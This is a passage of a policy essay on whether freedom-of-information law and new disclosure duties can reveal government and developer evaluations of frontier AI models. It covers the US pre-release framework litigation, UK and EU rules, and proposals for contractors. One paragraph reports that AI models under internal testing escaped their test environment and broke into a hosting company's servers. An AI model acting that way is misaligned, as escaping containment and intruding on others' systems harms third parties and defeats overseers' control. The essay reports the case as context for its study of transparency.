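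People briefed on that meeting are the main source for what the framework contains. Axios' *Scoop* reported that it covers only closed models, those whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration review the model, which stays in a high-security environment during the review. Few employees can use it, and their use is logged. The final version had no process for reporting incidents to the public.

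More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported. It also reported that some in the industry worried that companies that had not seen the framework might decline to take part because they did not know what they would be agreeing to.

### Protect Democracy's request and lawsuit

On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent the same request under the US Act to ONCD, OSTP, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) asked for the framework's text, records identifying the companies that had joined or might join, and records identifying the framework's legal authority. It asked similar questions about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies use AI to help find and fix software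 flaws. It also asked for the search terms each agency used, which would help in any dispute about whether officials had searched properly.

Protect Democracy requested expedited processing, which moves a request ahead of others. An agency must decide whether to grant it within ten calendar days. A requester whose main activity is informing the public qualifies by showing that the matter is urgent, that delay would damage an important interest, and that the request concerns federal government activity. The group pointed out that a cybersecurity law that GOLD EAGLE depends on was due to expire on 30 September, and that new models were already going through the review.

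None of the four agencies granted the request for speed. El-Mallawany (2026), in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, described their responses as the group's lawyer:

| Agency | Response by 1 September |
|---|---|
| ONCD | Said on the tenth day that it would take more than 20 days because of limited resources |
| OSTP | Said that it could not accept a request sent as an attachment, so the group pasted the text into an email |
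| Treasury | No acknowledgement |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | No acknowledgement |

The excuse from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) was plausible. Its *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) shows a backlog of 144 requests in the spring quarter, although the office received only 13 new requests and processed 110.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that takes effect before the case is decided. Such orders are uncommon in FOI cases, but judges have granted them when records would lose their value after an event such as an election or an impeachment trial. The group wanted the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and release the records by the end of the month, with a Vaughn index of anything they withheld (Protect Democracy (2026)).

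OSTP soon released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two senior officials who took part in the discussions. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the documents identifying trusted partners, the terms of GOLD EAGLE that companies received, and the legal authority for both programs.

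ONCD replied for all four agencies on 30 October. It withheld everything, despite an agreement the two sides reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The reply came 12 weeks after the request, which is quick for a complex case. The lawsuit probably sped it up, but had not yet produced any records.

### The 30 withheld records

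ONCD's letter came with an index of 30 records, totalling 60 pages. The AI news site behind Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised the entries:

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (other statutes), 5 (internal advice and privilege) |
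| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

ONCD also said that it could not separate out any part of the 60 pages for release.

The index shows that officials were approving trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before they finished the framework, and that developers gave ONCD lists of their customers, from which the partners came. The government cited only the draft order as a record of the legal authority behind the two programs. The published order relies on the president's powers in general terms and names no statute, so there may be no document that identifies a more specific power. The index lists nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, which could mean that no such document exists or that the search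 missed it.

### Whether the framework was classified

Exemption 1 covers only properly classified information. Protect Democracy argued in its *Complaint* (2026) that the framework was not classified, citing the order's wording and the official's remark to Axios. ONCD now argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

The remark is not decisive, because the official was unnamed and spoke of "things" in general. Courts usually treat a secret as officially disclosed only if the government has published the same specific information, and the official revealed nothing about the framework's terms. American rules also let the government classify a document after someone has requested it, provided a senior official takes responsibility for classifying that particular document. The framework could therefore have been unclassified on 3 August and properly classified by 30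 October.

The framework's use before October is better evidence for the requester. Companies returned edits on a draft, and officials showed the final version to a room of industry staff. Some employees of AI companies have the security clearance needed to see classified information, so this does not prove that the document was unclassified, but the government should be able to say whether everyone who saw it was cleared. Protect Democracy can also ask who classified the framework and when. If it was classified only after the lawsuit began, a judge may want to know what had changed.

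On the substance, the government can reasonably argue that releasing a document about guarding unreleased models would help a foreign intelligence service steal one, because the document may describe where officials keep the models and who can use them. But this argument is stronger for withholding some paragraphs than for withholding all seven pages. A rule giving officials 30 days for a review, for example, would not help anyone steal a model, and the order already made that rule public.

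Protect Democracy also told the court that it did not want classified information. If the judge finds the classification valid, the group will have trouble arguing that it should get the classified passages, and its best remaining claim will be for a partial release.

### The other exemptions

For Exemption 3, the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government, such as a description of a newly discovered flaw. The framework is a set of rules that officials wrote, so most of it does not seem to fit either term. The government could reply that companies contributed security procedures to it, or that giving defenders early access to a model is a defensive measure. The law's expiry would not help the requester, because its protections continue for information that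 companies shared while it was in force.

Exemption 5 is strongest for the draft order, which predates the final decision and includes discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel, the office that gives the government legal advice. The deliberative process privilege probably does not cover the finished framework, because the White House said it was complete. In 2001, the Supreme Court ruled that Exemption 5 did not cover letters between the Interior Department and Native American tribes that were pressing their own claims to water. AI companies negotiating the terms of their own review are in a similar position to those tribes.

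The government also claimed the presidential communications privilege, which can protect final documents. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected the same claim for an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, because officials had circulated it well beyond the president's advisers and were using it as policy. The decision does not bind other judges, but the framework has circulated more widely than the directive had, since people outside government have read it.

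Exemption 4 is a serious obstacle to obtaining the names of trusted partners. Companies commonly keep customer lists private, and a competitor could use one to approach a developer's most valuable clients. The exemption can cover names that officials copied from such a list into their own emails. It seems less likely to cover the rest of an email, such as any conditions that the government attached to its approval. Partners that have announced their early access have already made their names public.

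Bot Mutiny found no ruling on these claims as of 6 November. If the dispute continues, the judge could read the seven-page framework in private, which would take little time.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so the UK Act covers its records. Requests do not appear to have produced any unpublished evaluation of a named frontier model. Most of what the public knows about the institute's tests comes from its publications.

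Those publications show how much officials can release when they want to. In May 2024 the institute published results for five models but identified them by colour instead of by name. Later that year it and its American counterpart published joint tests of named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The British government has also published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The memoranda are general statements about cooperation, not detailed testing contracts, but they identify the companies and the subjects on which they work with the government.

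A British requester has one advantage over Protect Democracy, because DSIT would have to weigh the public interest before withholding a test result on grounds of national security or commercial harm. It would not have to do this for information from or about GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, whose cyber security branch is a natural partner for tests of hacking ability. DSIT could also argue that disclosure would damage relations with the United States, particularly for joint tests.

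A first request could therefore leave out the test results and ask how many models the institute tested before release each year, how many of those tests it published, and whether developers may block or edit publication. The last question matters because reassuring reports mean less if companies can block the unfavorable ones.

A requester could also ask DSIT whether the UK is one of the US government's trusted partners. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that the UK did not respond when Axios asked. DSIT might neither confirm nor deny that it holds this information.

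### Reports that go only to regulators

New laws require developers to send governments more information about frontier models, but restrict what the public can obtain.

| Law | What developers report | Access under FOI law |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days; summaries of the catastrophic risks of using models inside the company | Reports are exempt from the state's public records law |
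| New York's RAISE Act, taking effect in January 2027 | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Reports are exempt from the state's Freedom of Information Law |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most powerful models; technical documents that the Commission requests | Article 78 requires confidentiality, but requests remain possible under Regulation 1049/2001 |

The American exemptions apply to whole categories of report, so California's officials do not have to show that releasing a particular one would cause harm. Lawmakers chose this approach because an incident report may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed, and because a company that expects its report to become public may write less or decide that an event was not serious enough to report.

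But the exemptions also protect the regulator from scrutiny. If a company reports three incidents in which its safeguards failed and officials do nothing, the public may never find out. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymised and combined incident information. Few companies build frontier models, so the office may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep readers from guessing which companies were involved.

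Requesters can still ask for records other than the reports themselves, such as monthly counts of the reports received, the office's procedures for assessing them, and its letters to companies that reported late. Officials may redact passages that repeat what a company told them, but the exemption for reports should not cover the date of a letter or the fact that the office sent it.

The EU's rules are more flexible. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and security, but it does not exempt documents from Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents. Someone can request an incident report from the Commission, and the Commission would have to justify a refusal under the Regulation's own exceptions, some of which include a public interest test.

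The Commission may try to avoid examining each report. The EU's Court of Justice has allowed it to presume that whole files are confidential in some fields, including merger control. In 2020, however, the court upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a drug company's clinical study report, and held that the agency did not have to presume the whole report confidential. An AI model evaluation resembles a clinical study, since both test whether a product is safe enough for the public. The court has not decided which approach applies to reports under the AI Act.

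For now, the public depends heavily on what companies choose to publish. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported that existing state laws did not cover this kind of incident. OpenAI still published a 37-page technical report about six weeks later, explaining why its safeguards had failed. Outside evaluators also published their own analysis.

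### What officials could release safely

OpenAI's report suggests that an organisation can explain a serious failure without giving readers everything they would need to repeat it. Governments could use the same approach to divide most of their records on frontier models into parts to release and parts to withhold.

| Subject | Probably safe to release | Reasonable to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The steps, deadlines, responsible offices and grounds for objecting to a decision | The location and security of the computers that hold unreleased models |
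| Participants | Developers that have joined, criteria for choosing partners, number of partners by industry | Names of partners while only they have access |
| Test methods | The kinds of task, how many there were, and whether the model's safeguards were switched on | The tasks themselves, and prompts that defeat the safeguards |
| Results | Overall scores and comparisons with earlier models | Instructions for exploiting flaws that nobody has fixed |

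Suppose CAISI gives a new model 50 hacking tasks and the model completes 31, while the previous version completed 18. Publishing those two numbers would tell criminals that the new model is better at hacking, which they could discover themselves after its release. The public would learn that officials knew about the improvement before the release. A record of how the model broke into a hospital's software would be much more dangerous to publish, because readers could copy the method until the manufacturer fixed the flaw.

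Another reason to protect test tasks is that developers who had them could train a model on the answers, and the next evaluation would then overstate its abilities. The US Act has no exemption designed for this problem. Agencies once used Exemption 2 for internal material that would help people get round the rules, but in 2011 the Supreme Court confined it to personnel matters. The case concerned Navy maps showing how far explosions at a weapons store could cause damage. Agencies therefore have few exemptions for dangerous but unclassified information, which may encourage officials to classify more than they need to.

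The names of trusted partners are the hardest case. Publishing a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would show thieves where to steal it, and a small water company may be easier to break into than an AI developer. But if the government chooses partners in secret, nobody outside can check whether it favours companies with political connections. Publishing the criteria at once and the names after the model's general release would avoid much of the security risk, because by then anyone can use the model. The 28 messages in ONCD's index go back to June, so some may concern models that are already on sale. Delay would not remove the developers' commercial objection to revealing their customers, though officials could ask the partners whether they mind being named.

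The exact threshold for a covered model is also sensitive. It could show a foreign government which abilities worry American officials most. Some developers might train a model to score just below it, but keeping the threshold from the public does little to prevent that. The order allows officials to share their assessments with developers. Officials could publish the kinds of ability they measure and keep the cut-off scores secret.

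## Extending disclosure duties to AI developers

FOI law applies to public bodies, so a company that builds AI models can ignore a request for its own records. OpenAI chose to explain how its models broke into Hugging Face's servers, but an FOI request could not have forced it to. Requesters can use FOI law to get a developer's test results only if a government holds them.

The gap in freedom of information law that shields private contractors is older than modern AI. The Knight Institute essay gives the example of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke apart in 2003. NASA received dozens of records requests afterward, but requesters could not get the records of United Space Alliance, the Boeing and Lockheed Martin joint venture with major responsibility for the shuttle, because it was a private contractor. The essay adds that if the law exposes only the government's mistakes, people may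 come to distrust government while companies escape attention. It argues that companies supplying AI to governments should also have transparency duties.

### Records that contractors hold

Legislators could treat everything a contractor holds about a public contract as if the public body held it. The UK Act already covers records that a supplier keeps on an authority's behalf, but the contract often determines whether a record counts as held on the authority's behalf. Pinsent Masons' *MPs urged to extend FOI regime to public sector suppliers* describes a bill that the Campaign for Freedom of Information, a British pressure group, asked MPs to introduce. The bill would cover all information a contractor holds about a public service contract, whatever the contract says.

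Ireland has had a similar rule since 1997. Irish law treats a service provider's records as the public body's own if they relate to the service, and the provider must hand them over when the body asks. Under such a rule, the council in the earlier example could not answer "not held" on the grounds that its supplier had kept the fraud model's test results.

The rule works less well for frontier models. A developer sells the same model to millions of customers and usually tests it before any council buys it, so the developer can argue that the tests are unrelated to the council's contract. If the council bought the model through a reseller, the developer may not be a contractor.

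### Private companies with public functions

European environmental law places the duty to disclose information directly on some private companies. Britain's Environmental Information Regulations, which implement an EU directive, cover any body that "carries out functions of public administration".

In 2009 Fish Legal, the legal arm of the Angling Trust, asked two privatised water companies about discharges, clean-up operations and emergency overflows. Emily Shirley, a private individual, asked a third company about sewerage capacity in her village. All three companies said they did not have to answer, according to UK Human Rights Blog (2015).

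The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a private company can count as a public authority if the law gives it special powers that ordinary companies lack, or if a public authority influences it so heavily that it has no genuine autonomy in providing environmental services. In February 2015, after a dispute lasting nearly six years, Britain's Upper Tribunal found that the water companies had special powers but were not under such control. Landmark Chambers' *Fish Legal v Information Commissioner* explains that a company with special powers must answer requests for any environmental information it holds.

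In June 2026, the Upper Tribunal extended this idea in *NNB Generation Company (HPC) Ltd v Information Commissioner and Fish Legal*, which concerned the private company building the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station. The company can buy land compulsorily, discharge into watercourses and make byelaws with criminal penalties. It argued that it had no duty to build anything and had simply applied for these powers, but the judge said that how a company acquires its powers is irrelevant.

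The company also warned that the reasoning might affect the holders of 140 development consents and more than 550 electricity generation licences. The judge answered that a licence alone would not be enough, but that if many bodies met the whole definition, "so be it". Nobody has yet decided whether the company must release the information Fish Legal wanted about the protection of fish.

Most AI developers would fail this test, because training and selling a model requires no special power over other people. Builders of large data centres in England are more likely to pass, because since January 2026 they have been able to apply to use the planning procedure that gave the Hinkley company many of its powers. A builder that gained compulsory purchase powers might count as a public authority, if a tribunal also accepted that the law had entrusted it with a service of public interest. Even then,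 requesters could ask only for environmental information, such as the site's use of electricity and water.

Parliament could instead declare that frontier developers perform a public function and must answer requests on any subject, but it would then have to explain why selling a chatbot is a public function when selling a car is not.

### Private records needed to protect a right

South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right to information that another person holds, if they require it to exercise or protect any right. Under section 50 of the *Promotion of Access to Information Act* (2000), private bodies must release records that meet this test unless one of the Act's grounds for refusal applies. A requester therefore has to name the right and explain why they require the record to exercise or protect it, which they do not have to do under the UK and US Acts.

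The Vaal Environmental Justice Alliance used the Act to ask ArcelorMittal, a large steelmaker, for its environmental master plan and for records about a waste site. The company at first claimed not to know of its own plan, then accused the group of a "fishing expedition" and of acting as a parallel regulator. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal ordered disclosure in *Company Secretary of Arcelormittal South Africa v Vaal Environmental Justice Alliance* (2014). It held that "required" means "reasonably required" in the circumstances. The company's history of pollution counted against it, as did laws that encourage the public to help protect the environment. An AI developer could argue that neither factor applies to it.

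Requests to technology companies have been much less successful. In early 2024 the Campaign for Free Expression, a South African advocacy group, asked Google, Meta, TikTok and X for their risk assessments and other records, and how they would protect that May's election from disinformation. When it received no substantive reply, it made formal requests under the Act.

Meta, Google, X and TikTok all refused. Meta's lawyers wrote that the company was a Delaware corporation with no legal presence in South Africa, according to TechCentral, a local news site. Google also said it was based abroad and held its data there. X denied that South African law had jurisdiction. TikTok said the Act did not apply but offered general assurances, and Google volunteered some information in an informal letter. The group's own account in Daily Maverick, *Social media giants silent on how they will deal with threats*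 (2024), says that none of the companies supplied the documents. Meta and Google issued public statements about the election, but these left out their risk assessments and how they would measure their performance.

South Africa's Information Regulator rejected Meta's argument after a preliminary investigation and opened a full one, according to the Press Council of South Africa's *Investigation launched into Meta's attempt to avoid South African law* (2024). In November 2025, almost 18 months after the election, the regulator was still in what it called a "battle" with Meta and Google. Moonstone's *Information Regulator turns to SAPS over PAIA non-compliance* reports that the regulator had sought a legal opinion on its powers over foreign companies and would go to court if the opinion was favourable. Mawson (2025), in *SA's information watchdog takes on 'Big Tech'*, names the complainant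 as Platform Transparency, so the regulator may have received more than one complaint.

Establishing jurisdiction might not produce the records. Werksmans' *The regulator is watching* (2026) explains that the regulator cannot fine a company that ignores its orders under the Act and has to lodge a criminal complaint against the responsible officer. The regulator wants Parliament to let it impose fines and release the information itself if a body has not complied within 180 days. Even with these powers, it could not release files that exist only on a server in California. Local companies are easier to pursue, and in June 2026 the regulator issued an order under the Act to the mining company Sibanye Stillwater.

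### Publication without a request

A law can also list what developers must publish, so that nobody has to request it. California's SB 53 already does this for some safety documents. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act*, a US House of Representatives bill from March 2026, would go further on test results. It covers a model's performance in evaluations, including how it handles questions about cybersecurity and about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

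The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, would write the detailed rules. LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* explains that companies would post the information on their own websites and send it to a central FTC site in machine-readable form. They could give the FTC cybersecurity-sensitive material without publishing it. The bill creates no new penalties and relies on the FTC's existing powers, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

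Clinical trial reporting shows why enforcement matters. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public website, normally within a year of finishing. When Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked more than 4,000 trials in 2020, only 41 percent had met the deadline, and the regulator had not fined anyone.

Publication duties also cover only what legislators thought to include, and the company writes the report itself. A reader who finds a gap in the report has no right to ask for the underlying records. FOI requests, by contrast, can uncover documents that were never meant for publication, such as the DWP's fairness analysis.

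### Access for vetted researchers and auditors

Vetted researchers can see material that would be unsafe to publish. The EU's Digital Services Act provides a template, although it covers very large online platforms and search engines, not AI models as such. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for a platform's internal data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and show that they can keep the data secure. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if access would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The researchers must publish their results free of charge.

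Independent auditors could examine the same material regularly, and several American proposals would require this. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose full name includes "Independent Evaluation", according to MLex's *US House lawmakers introduce law to establish oversight of advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI also proposed a framework that depends on outside assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that most of the institutions and measurement methods the framework needs do not exist yet. The framework is much more detailed about overriding state laws.

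Vetted access, unlike FOI law, lets only approved people request information. Joshua Kroll and other computer scientists have argued that a company can be accountable by proving that its system followed the rules, without publishing how it works. The Knight Institute essay objects that this leaves the public out. A journalist or a tenant would not qualify for access and would have to trust people chosen by a regulator or the company.

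### One request under each approach

Suppose the council in the earlier example uses a language model to draft notes on benefit claims. Before releasing the model, its California developer tested whether it could help someone grow a dangerous virus. With its safeguards off, the model answered 140 of 200 laboratory questions correctly, while specialists averaged 90. With the safeguards on, it answered six and refused the rest.

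A requester asks the developer for the scores, the test method, the questions with the model's answers, and the managers' memo approving the release. The table gives estimates of what each approach would yield.

| Approach | Scores | Method | Questions and answers | Release memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor coverage | Unlikely | Unlikely | No | No |
| Environmental law on public functions | No | No | No | No |
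| South African right to private records | Possible, if the Act reaches foreign companies | Possible | Unlikely | Possible |
| Publication duty | Likely | Summary only | No | No |
| Vetted access | Likely, for the researcher | Likely, for the researcher | Possible, for the researcher | Unlikely |

The council's contract would help someone obtain the test results only if the developer had run the tests for the council, or if the law counted every test of a product as part of the service. Environmental law would not apply, both because the developer has no special powers and because a score on laboratory questions is not information about the environment in any ordinary sense.

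In South Africa the requester could cite the right to life, but would have to show why this test was reasonably required to protect it. If she succeeded, the Act would also bar the company from using the commercial exemption to withhold product test results that would reveal a serious public safety risk. But she would have to argue that the results reveal such a risk without having seen them.

The value of a publication duty depends on its wording. If the law required only "safety test results", a developer could report that the model answered six of 200 questions with its safeguards on. Readers would not learn that the model had outscored the specialists without those safeguards, or what a criminal could obtain by defeating them. The law would need to require the scores with and without safeguards, along with the specialists' average.

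A vetted researcher could check whether the test was valid. She might find that a textbook answers 80 of the 140 questions, so the score overstated the danger, or that the developer had left out the hardest stage of the work. The public would get her conclusion without the dangerous answers. It would probably not get the memo, which could show whether managers had known about the problem, because vetted access is usually meant for research into risks, not into managers' decisions.

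### Objections and replies

Disclosure could help someone misuse a model. This is a good reason to withhold the virus questions and the model's answers, but a weak one to withhold the scores. Legislators would have to write an exemption for dangerous technical detail, because the US Act has none to copy and a company cannot classify its documents the way a government can.

Developers also want to protect trade secrets. According to the Knight Institute essay, technology companies have successfully lobbied for trade agreements that protect source code from disclosure. But a test score is much less useful to a competitor than code. Some laws already favour safety over commercial secrecy, as South Africa's does for test results. Under the British environmental rules, an authority cannot withhold information about emissions on the grounds of commercial confidentiality.

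The Confederation of British Industry, an employers' group, argued that extending the UK Act would raise companies' costs, according to Pinsent Masons' *Companies to stay outside Freedom of Information regime*. The size of the burden depends on the company. If Parliament gave private bodies the limit that applies to central government, 1,000 requests a year that each reached it would cost £600,000 at the official rate:

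1,000 × £600 = £600,000

A frontier developer could easily handle disclosure requests that take 24 hours each to answer, but a supplier with eight staff would find even ten difficult, because they would take 240 hours. Legislators could exempt small firms, though a small firm may well have built the model used to decide who loses a benefit.

Competitors would probably send many of the requests. Companies already dominate use of the US Act, and Bloch-Wehba notes that some make substantial profits by collecting and reselling government records. South Africa's Act requires requesters to name a right, which makes it harder for a company to use that Act merely to study a rival. Publishing the information also reduces the problem, because every competitor receives it at once and the developer answers only one set of questions.

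Developers might also tell regulators less if the public could read their reports. British environmental law partly protects information that companies volunteer, but authorities cannot withhold it automatically, according to Pinsent Masons' *Supplier-provided environmental information may be subject to disclosure by public authorities*. The objection is weaker when the law requires a report, because companies risk a penalty for leaving out required facts.

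Candour inside the company is harder to protect, because if the public could request every dangerous-capability test, a developer could avoid embarrassment by running fewer tests or not recording the results. A disclosure duty alone would then reward the developers that know least about their models. Legislators can reduce this risk by also requiring developers to run certain tests and keep certain records, as some rules require of public bodies.

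### Who supports and opposes extension

For almost two decades, British politicians have discussed extending the UK Freedom of Information Act to contractors without doing it. The Ministry of Justice decided against it after a consultation in 2007 and 2008. Labour promised an extension in 2012, while in opposition, and again before it won the 2024 election. In 2019 Elizabeth Denham, then the Information Commissioner, told Parliament that the access laws were "no longer fit for purpose" because so many organisations now deliver public services, as Pinsent Masons reported.

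In the United States, supporters of new duties have focused on publication and outside evaluation. The transparency bill has backers in both parties. Mike Lawler, a Republican, said Americans "deserve to know how these systems are built", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), a Democrat. Supporters outside Congress include Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. An Illinois bill acknowledges that major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but finds that not all developers have reported consistently or sufficiently and that reporting should be mandatory.

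Much of the American dispute is about whether the federal government or the states should make the rules. MLex reported that critics of one federal proposal with auditing duties said it would override too many state laws, and that its sponsors took some of their comments into account. A weak federal duty could leave the public with less information if it replaced stronger state duties.

Companies and governments are also trying to narrow existing access. Spivack wrote in October 2026 that AI companies seeking permission to build data centres were pressing state and local governments to treat information about their plans as trade secrets. Canada's federal government has proposed narrowing its Access to Information Act. The information commissioner, Caroline Maynard, warned that this could exclude "entire swaths of government-held records" (Bronskill, 2026, *Bid to narrow transparency law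 'a move in the wrong direction'*). Such cuts would also affect what the public can learn about developers, because requesters can obtain a test report that a company has given to a government only while the law covers the government's copy.
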